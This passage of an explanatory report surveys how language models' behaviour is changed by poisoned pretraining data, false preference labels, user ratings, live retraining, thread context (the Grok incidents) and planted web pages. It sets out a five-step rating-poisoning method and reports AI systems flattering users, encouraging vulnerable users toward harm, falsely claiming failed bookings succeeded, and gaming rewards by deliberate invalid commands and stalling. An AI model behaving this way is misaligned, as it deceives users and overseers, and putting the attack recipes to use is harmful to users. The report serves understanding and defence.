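Checking the data can work better. Wan and colleagues ranked their training examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted the answers, since it tends to do worse on poisoned examples. Deleting the worst-predicted 6.3% of the data removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of the texts that mentioned James Bond, and its accuracy on ordinary texts was 3% lower. The researchers ran this check after the model had gone through the data twice, and the timing mattered. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have required deleting 53.2% of the data.

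Another option is to remove the backdoor with further training. Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching models more examples in which they answered German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training of this kind brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The operator didn't need to know the trigger, only what kind of behaviour to correct. Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, so they might remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests without noticing it. They would be less likely to correct a preference for one company's products if they had no reason to suspect it.

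Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether backdoors survive later training. In one cited by Souly and colleagues, backdoors that caused gibberish survived, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In another, by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. The models in that experiment got their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the result doesn't settle whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive.

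*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. The researchers found a pattern associated with honesty in the activations of the original Llama model and used it to adjust the misaligned model's activations as it answered. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one version of the method and to 20.8% with the other. Honesty rose above its original level, so an operator who tested only for honesty might conclude that the model had fully recovered.

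### Commercial models

In early 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. None of the later experiments was such an attack either. Souly and colleagues changed a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which alters only the customer's own copy. NYU Langone writes that the medical researchers injected falsehoods into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but this appears to be a mistake, since they poisoned copies of the Pile.

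None of these studies documents a commercial model whose values changed because somebody poisoned its pretraining data. Such a case would be hard to prove. An investigator would have to trace the behaviour to particular documents among trillions of tokens and show that somebody planted them to change the model. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect this data, and intent would be hard to show because the open web already contains plenty of bigotry and false medical claims written with no thought of training an AI.

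## User ratings as a route into training, from 2023

Operators ask users for ratings, whereas an outsider who plants a web page can't be sure that a developer will collect it. But a rating can only make one of the model's own answers more or less likely, while the outsider can write anything in a web page.

### False labels and the reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how many false labels it takes to plant a backdoor. Their attacker is an annotator, recruited by a developer to write prompts and mark the less harmful of two answers from the model. The annotator cannot write the answers or interfere with later training. To plant the backdoor, the attacker asks for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If this works, anyone who adds the word to a request can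 get help that the chatbot would normally refuse.

The researchers simulated the attack with a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. They added the trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used its scores to train the chatbot. For the attack to work, the false labels had to affect both the reward model and the chatbot trained on its scores.

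False labels on 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all, were enough to corrupt the reward model. When trained on honest labels, a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the harmless answer the higher score in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. With the false labels included, this fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger, so the model usually gave the harmful answer the higher score. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

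The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were false. A share of 3% was enough if the researchers ran the last stage of training twice, or if all the false labels concerned a single topic, murder. The murder backdoor worked poorly on other topics, however. Chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion weights needed about the same share of false comparisons.

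In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer labels anything. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that preference tuning tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree. When the attack did create a working backdoor, it worked even on topics that the attacker's prompts had not covered. Training a model to imitate the same poisoned examples, without a reward model, did not have this broad effect.

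The experiment assumed a developer who never checks the labels and uses the same prompts in both stages. Under those conditions, one dishonest annotator on a team of twenty could supply the necessary 5% alone. On a chatbot with millions of users, reaching the same share would take a large campaign. But Rando and Tramèr warn that keeping the data clean may be even harder when a developer automatically collects feedback from so many untrusted people.

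### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ratings probably helped change ChatGPT for all its users, although no attacker was involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the GPT-4o update, why its tests missed the sycophancy, and how it withdrew the update.

During preference tuning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

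As a made-up example, suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.75 to 0.54. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely. Only the weight that the operator gives to users' opinions has changed. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

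OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for before launch. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

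The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model that pleases people too much would probably do well on such a test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without altering the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no retraining because OpenAI still had the old weights.

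How much users' ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no separate figure for any of the changes. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of what happens when training gives more weight to user reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to these predictions. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

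| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The chatbot learned to end conversations, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

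Rewarding the model for predicted hearts also worked against safety, because people rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that led the reward model to penalise refusals, but this helped only slightly. They kept adversarial feedback in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

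Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so the 28% increase meant roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. With so few people reacting, a small group could have a noticeable influence. The reward model was trained on 100,000 replies with hearts, so an attacker who added 1,000 would have supplied about 1%. Han and colleagues did not test what such a campaign could achieve.

### Models that learn whom to please

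The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering in general, which helped OpenAI notice the problem within days. Training on ratings can also produce harmful behaviour that only a few users see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

Researchers repeatedly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In one set of conversations, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

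The chatbot could tell the two groups apart because each conversation included background about the user, which made the easily influenced users sound gullible or dependent on the therapist. The effect also appeared when the researchers used other differences between the groups. A model that treats everyone alike gets lower ratings from one group or the other, so training favours whatever lets it distinguish them.

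This resembles a backdoor triggered by the user's own profile, except that nobody planted it. Williams and colleagues did not run such an attack, but they suggest that users could also create a backdoor on purpose, by rewarding harmful answers until the model gives them to anyone with a similar profile.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the behaviour. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the chatbot encouraging harmful behaviour but improved its scores on the tests. An operator who relied on those scores could therefore think the safety examples had worked.

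Filtering the conversations before training helped in some cases. In another part of the study, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, a subtler behaviour that the filter missed.

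No real users took part, and real people are less consistent than language models instructed to reward a certain kind of answer. Researchers can't easily run such an experiment with people who are tempted by drugs. But harmful behaviour also increased sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

### LLM Hypnosis

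Rando and Tramèr's attacker was one of the developer's own annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what an ordinary user could do with only a chat window and two rating buttons. Its attacks target the facts a model states and the code it writes. The MIT researchers have since revised the paper.

The obvious difficulty is that the user cannot write the answer. A model that believes there is no such animal as a "wag" will not normally claim otherwise, so there is nothing to reward. The attack gets around this in five steps:

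1. The attacker chooses a question that other people might ask and a false answer to it.
2. They give the model the false answer and a true one, tell it to pick between them at random, and add the question.
3. If the model gives the false answer, they click thumbs-up. If it gives the true one, they click thumbs-down.
4. They repeat this until they have submitted a few hundred ratings.
5. The operator includes the ratings in the next round of preference tuning.

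Models follow the instruction to pick at random fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, the two smaller models used in later steps, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. The researchers used GPT-5 only in this step and did not retrain it.

The main experiments used a form of preference tuning called KTO, which learns from single answers that people have liked or disliked. For each rated answer, it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

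loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

r = log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The old probability comes from the model before tuning, and z measures how far its answers to this prompt have drifted overall since then. The setting β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

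Before tuning, the new and old probabilities are the same, so r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. Suppose the false answer has a probability of 50% and the attacker has given it a thumbs-up. If training raises its probability to 80%, r becomes log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and the loss falls to about 0.488, ignoring any change in z. A thumbs-down for the true answer also pushes the model towards the false one, because the loss then falls as the true answer becomes less likely.

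The push is strongest when the two answers are about equally likely. An attacker would rarely get a chance to reward a false answer that the model almost never gave, and would have little left to change if the model nearly always gave it. For a choice between two answers, the average push per rating at the start of tuning is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the false answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%.

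The loss refers only to the attacker's strange prompt, which nobody else will type. The false answer spreads to ordinary questions because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. After one small training step on an answer with a thumbs-up, the change for an ordinary question is approximately:

change in log(probability of the false answer) ≈ k × (a · q)

Here k is a positive number that depends on the loss and the size of the step. The list a records how much each weight affects the false answer's probability after the attacker's prompt, and q records the same for the ordinary question. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the same weights raise the false answer's probability in both cases, the sum is positive, and rewarding the answer after one prompt makes it more likely after the other.

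The formula does not guarantee that the two lists will match, but including the ordinary question in the attacker's prompt should make them more alike, and the results support this. When the prompt contained only the random choice, the model later picked the false claim in 51% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5% before the attack. Adding the question raised this to 65%. When the researchers gave themselves direct access to the training data and rewarded false answers to the plain question, the figure was 97%.

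| Test | Tuning method | Poisoned examples | Rate of poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, invented animals | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% (5% before) |
| Multiple choice, false financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean ones | 73% (34% without poisoning) |
| Writing code with a security flaw | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Multiple choice, invented animals | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
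| Open questions, invented animals | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |
| Open questions, false claims | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The multiple-choice tests offered two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The 51% figure is therefore better evidence that the model stopped rejecting the claim than that it came to accept it. The news result, where the false claims included a sudden 9% fall in the stock market, is stronger evidence of acceptance. But the small model already picked the false news 34% of the time without poisoning, so the attack accounts for only about half of the 73%. The effect persisted with 100 clean examples for every poisoned one, much as a near-constant number of documents was enough to poison pretraining. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings fail to cancel the attack because they concern other subjects.

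The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 40% of the training data poisoned, in datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the news. Getting false claims into 16% of answers took 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the data, in an experiment the researchers call preliminary. The attack on code was more effective, probably because the model could already write the insecure version and the attack only had to make that version more likely.

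The tuning method also mattered a great deal. DPO, a common alternative to KTO, learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Hillel and colleagues describe its results as comparable to KTO's, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51–65%. They argue that the weakness comes from preference tuning in general and not from one formula. The DPO result suggests that the formula can still determine whether an attack is serious or marginal.

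The researchers retrained two models with about 7 billion weights each and could not examine the safeguards of commercial systems. KTO and DPO also learn from ratings directly, whereas OpenAI combines several reward signals and Meta uses separate reward models. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that such an extra stage can absorb many false labels. Hundreds of similar prompts from one account would also stand out. A filter that discards everything from a suspicious user, as Meta tried with BlenderBot, could remove them all unless the attacker had spread them over many accounts.

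As with poisoned pretraining data, ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the attack. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed.

### Products that retrain on live use

An attack through ratings works only if the operator trains on them, and operators differ in how soon they do so. The code editor Cursor is exceptionally fast. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether people accept or reject its suggestions. According to the paper, most other providers use fixed datasets or paid annotators and release a new model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent.

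Meta retrains its model more slowly, but on more personal conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

| Product | User behaviour used in training | How often the model changed | Main checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours during training | None specific to the data |
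| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work, including its edits | As often as every five hours | Automated tests before release; monitoring afterwards |
| Meta's AI characters | Conversations, continued chats and thumbs-up reactions | Eight versions from August 2024 to April 2025 | Filtering, paid annotators, attempts by testers to provoke unsafe answers, A/B tests |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in the April 2025 update | Five major updates in about a year | Automated tests, expert testers, safety tests, A/B tests |

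Meta's process allows the most inspection. It first filters conversations for safety and privacy, then removes prompts that closely resemble each other, which would probably remove part of an attack made up of hundreds of similar requests. Meta also limits each character to 3% of the conversations so that popular characters don't dominate the training. This limit would also restrict a group of users who flooded one character with abuse, but it would do less against a group that spread its messages over many characters.

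Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so they took the main reward from trained annotators. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or click thumbs-up only to help select example answers for fine-tuning.

The twelfth version failed despite these precautions. Before its release, a reward model rated it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. Meta concluded that training had fitted the model too closely to users' conversations. In the A/B test, people who chatted with the characters used them 2.9% less. Meta now treats a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning.

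The next three versions did better on engagement, which was how Meta measured success. An A/B test of engagement has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them. Meta separately required each version to pass its safety tests.

Cursor's reward for Tab shows how directly users' behaviour can shape a model. In a simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

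0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so one person's clicks would ordinarily have very little effect.

Composer learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second habit by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward in both cases.

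Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to spot, because people who want to get work done will complain. Users are less likely to complain about a change they cannot see. Jackson and colleagues describe no defence against deliberately false feedback, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time to read the data. Before each release, Cursor runs automated tests for a general decline in coding ability. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the insecure code still worked and the model's general test scores held steady, so Cursor's tests could miss a similar change unless they also checked for the particular flaw.

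## Grok and the posts it replied to, 2025

Ratings can change a chatbot only after the operator retrains it, but in July 2025 other people's posts seemed to change Grok within hours, without retraining. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X (formerly Twitter) when users tag it in a thread to ask whether a claim is true or who is right in an argument. The software then gives the model earlier posts from the thread, so its context often contains text by strangers who never meant to address it.

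### The events of July

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on. On Friday 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Two days later, at 7:01 pm Eastern time, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

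The worst replies came on Tuesday 8 July. An X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg had cheered the deaths of children in the Texas floods, calling them "future fascists". Tufekci (2025) explains in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* that the account was fake and designed to stir outrage. When someone asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", echoing an antisemitic meme. The identification was almost certainly wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a 2021 TikTok post.

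Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that when asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Grok also called itself MechaHitler, the name of a video game villain. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

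That day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, deleted many of the posts and stopped Grok from replying in text. On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The same day, xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, as planned. The company apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" late on Friday night.

By then, Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland was planning to report xAI to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians, according to Maginative. Both governments objected to comments about other people, so the problem was not limited to the Steinberg posts.

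### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI's apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed an update to the software that runs before the model. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, this update added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's context. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, and made it "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

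The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". By this account, Grok's weights never changed, and deleting the instructions was enough to fix the problem.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions and observing whether the bad replies stop. They blamed three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This removed a reason to hold back.
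- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." xAI singled this line out. It made Grok put consistency with the earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post. According to xAI, Grok sometimes ignored its core values in order to be engaging.

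In most threads, these instructions would do little harm. If somebody jokes about football, Grok replies with another joke. But in a thread full of abuse about a Jewish surname, a reply that matches the tone is also abusive. The ban on repetition may have made this worse, because Grok had to add something of its own rather than restate a hateful post.

This differs from ordinary prompt injection because the trolls' posts didn't have to contain any instruction. xAI itself had instructed the model to follow their tone. Someone who knew nothing about the fault and was only abusing another user could have affected what Grok wrote next. Those who noticed the fault and deliberately goaded Grok were manipulating its values, but the faulty update had made this much easier.

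### Replies that users had not asked for

Engadget noted that some of the antisemitic replies were unprompted. The remark about Steinberg's surname seems to be one of them, since eWeek reports that the user had only asked Grok to identify a person. If the users didn't bring up the subject, hostile manipulation is a poor explanation for these replies.

The rest of the conversation was less neutral. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'*, citing Rolling Stone, reports that Grok had apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse aimed at the Steinberg account. According to CBS News, users also noticed that Grok seemed to draw on far-right troll accounts. The question that led Grok to bring up Hitler came in the comments on a post by Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a platform known for extremist content. Both replies therefore fit xAI's explanation, even though neither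 question mentioned Jews or Hitler.

Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok also brought up Steinberg in other posts, unprompted, which is harder to explain. Another of the outdated instructions required Grok to mention any news or world event related to a post. xAI did not blame this instruction, but it may have helped spread the story. Grok also kept making antisemitic comments after users had pointed out its mistake, sometimes in the same conversation where it had acknowledged the error. A model that followed only the latest post would presumably have changed its tone, but the abusive posts and Grok's own replies were still in the context.

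A conversation about Hollywood is harder to reconcile with xAI's explanation. A user had written that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know", and another asked Grok what there was to know. Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes", forced diversity and historical revisionism. Someone then asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". That last question was leading, but Grok had already brought up race in response to a vague question.

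Fast Company (2025) dates the first of these answers to a Saturday. That must have been 5 July, because *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reported on the exchange the next day. xAI added the published line about politically incorrect claims on Sunday evening, and the outdated instructions did not arrive until Monday night, so neither can have caused the Saturday answer.

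Grok may already have changed before then. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* cites an earlier answer, found by NBC News, in which Grok criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. One earlier answer is weak evidence of a change, but if Grok did change, the cause could have been further training or an unpublished instruction from xAI. The company's explanation is plausible for the worst posts of 8 July but incomplete for the week as a whole.

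xAI called the faulty code "deprecated", which also implies that it had used these instructions before. If they caused no similar outbreak then, the threads, the model or the rest of the prompt must have been different in July.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could see when xAI changed Grok's published system prompt and test the effects. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, a connection for programmers that let reporters supply xAI's past prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the prompt of 16 May but named the left under the prompt of 6 July. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses that ran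 without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

This is good evidence that an operator can change a chatbot's politics with a few sentences, without new weights or hostile users. It doesn't test xAI's account of 8 July, because the outdated instructions were not in the published prompt and the newspaper asked its questions separately, not inside abusive threads. Once xAI had disclosed the three lines, someone could have tried them through the API, but a fair test would also have needed the deleted posts and the same version of the model. Only xAI could confirm when the faulty code ran or whether the weights had stayed the same. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the company publishes little about Grok's training data or how it trains the model's values.

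*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026), the largest public collection of Grok's replies, contains about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. Three annotators read them and found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. Usually, a user had asked it to play a character or had used slang and profanity, which it then copied. This supports the idea that Grok picked up the tone of the posts around it, but doesn't settle the question.

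But the software found no identity attacks, a category that should include the remarks about Jewish surnames. Either it missed them or they weren't in the collection. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, and they also reduced their sampling in July. The text of one insulting reply includes its date, 17 March, so Grok could be abusive months before the faulty update, though swearing at a user is much milder than praising Hitler.

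### An instruction from inside the company

In May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by discussing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. A user who asked about a pitcher's pay, for example, got a reply that did not mention baseball. Users were clearly not to blame, because nothing in their conversations could have led the model to that subject. It kept appearing in unrelated threads, so the cause had to be something they all shared.

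xAI confirmed this the next day. It said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The replies are strong evidence that someone had changed the instructions. That the change was unauthorised rests on the company's word.

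Users had found a similar case in February, when they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Its responses revealed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of doing so. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee for the change and said the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to The Decoder. Publishing the prompts would have exposed an edit like the one in May, but it did not expose the July fault, because for 16 hours the software gave Grok outdated instructions that were not in the published prompt.

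### "Adversarial prompting" in November

On 20 November 2025, Musk again blamed users after Grok had been telling people that he would be a better film star than Tom Cruise and a "better communist than Joseph Stalin". He wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model does something its maker meant to prevent.

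Some of the questions did fit Musk's description of "adversarial prompting". Salon (2025) reports that they soon became vulgar and increasingly ludicrous, and by then people were evidently competing for the silliest answer. But many of the prompts were open-ended, according to The Daily Beast. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that Musk did not explain how such seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. Even when a user invents an absurd contest, the model still picks the winner.

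Training is another possible cause. Three days earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had reported sycophancy test results for a new version of the model. The Decoder and Gizmodo report that the score had risen from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 or 0.23, depending on whether the new model reasoned before answering. The timing suggests a link, but sycophancy alone would not explain a steady preference for Musk. It would lead the model to flatter whomever the user seemed to admire, and someone who asks an open question about Musk hasn't expressed a view to agree with.

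Grok had already shown some deference to Musk. In July, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt did not tell it to. xAI explained that the model identified xAI as its developer and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction, quoted by Willison (2025), that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. A similar tendency could have produced the praise in November without an attack by users or an order from Musk.

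Asking Grok the same questions about other famous people would have helped to test Musk's claim. If Grok had praised them just as extravagantly, the questions would have been the likely cause, but they would not have been enough to explain praise given only to Musk. The viral screenshots can't settle this, and xAI was deleting the posts.

### Deciding who changed a chatbot

A hateful or fawning reply can look the same whether the thread, the operator's instructions or the model's training caused it. Distinguishing these causes requires a test that changes one of them and keeps the other two fixed.

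| Suspected cause | What to expect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the thread | Bad replies cluster in hostile or leading threads | Ask the same question in a new thread |
| The operator's instructions | Replies change suddenly across unrelated threads | Give the model the same thread with and without the instructions |
| Training | Bad replies persist in new threads and without the instructions | Compare the old and new weights on identical text |

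Anyone can do the first test while the chatbot is running. The second requires the full instructions, including any that the operator hasn't published, and the third requires the old weights, which usually only the company has.

The causes can also work together. In a made-up example, Grok posts abuse in 1 of every 1,000 replies to hostile threads under its normal instructions. Under the outdated instructions, it does so in 200 of every 1,000 replies to hostile threads, but still only 1 of every 1,000 replies to friendly ones. Removing either the hostile posts or the outdated instructions would prevent nearly all of the abuse, so blaming either the trolls or xAI would identify a necessary cause. But xAI could delete its instructions at once, and it could not rid X of trolls.

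A company that can't blame users will still find some of its own faults easier to admit than others. A rogue employee or a piece of old code is embarrassing but quick to fix. Faulty training is more expensive to fix, and admitting to it in July would have cast doubt on Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after the Hitler posts.

xAI's apology is more credible than Musk's first explanation, because the company accepted that its own software was at fault. It still left out the line about politically incorrect claims, which suited Musk's stated wishes and which NPR and Tufekci both connected with the outbreak. On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed such claims, so it apparently did not consider the line dangerous.

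The company's statements about training are also hard to reconcile. On 8 July, xAI thanked X's users for helping it "update the model where training could be improved", but in its apology it said that the model had not been the problem. Musk had earlier complained that Grok had trained on "far too much garbage".

When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it sometimes replied "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor's posts. xAI then instructed the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

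## Planted web pages and altered memories, 2025–2026

Grok 4 picked up the name MechaHitler from a web search. Similarly, some people now publish material online hoping an assistant will find and repeat it. Some companies also try to get assistants to save favourable notes about them in memory, which could influence later conversations. Neither method changes the model's weights, but a planted page can still reach many users.

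### How an assistant answers from the web

An assistant with web search typically works in four steps:

1. It turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with a short extract.
3. The assistant's software selects some of these results and may download the full pages.
4. The software adds the selected text to the context, and the model writes an answer based on it, usually with links.

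An outsider can influence the result by getting a page through the second and third steps, and the page doesn't necessarily have to be on a well-known website. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI search and ordinary search retrieve substantially different pages, and suggests that this may help businesses that rank badly in ordinary results. It also found that AI search was less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for the company's AI products. If the reputable sites on a subject block the crawler, an unreliable site has less competition.

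A false web page faces the least competition on subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, which researchers call data voids. If an assistant reads ten pages to find out whether a famous museum opens on Mondays, one false page has to compete with nine that agree with each other. But a false page about a contest that somebody invented yesterday may be the only page on the subject.

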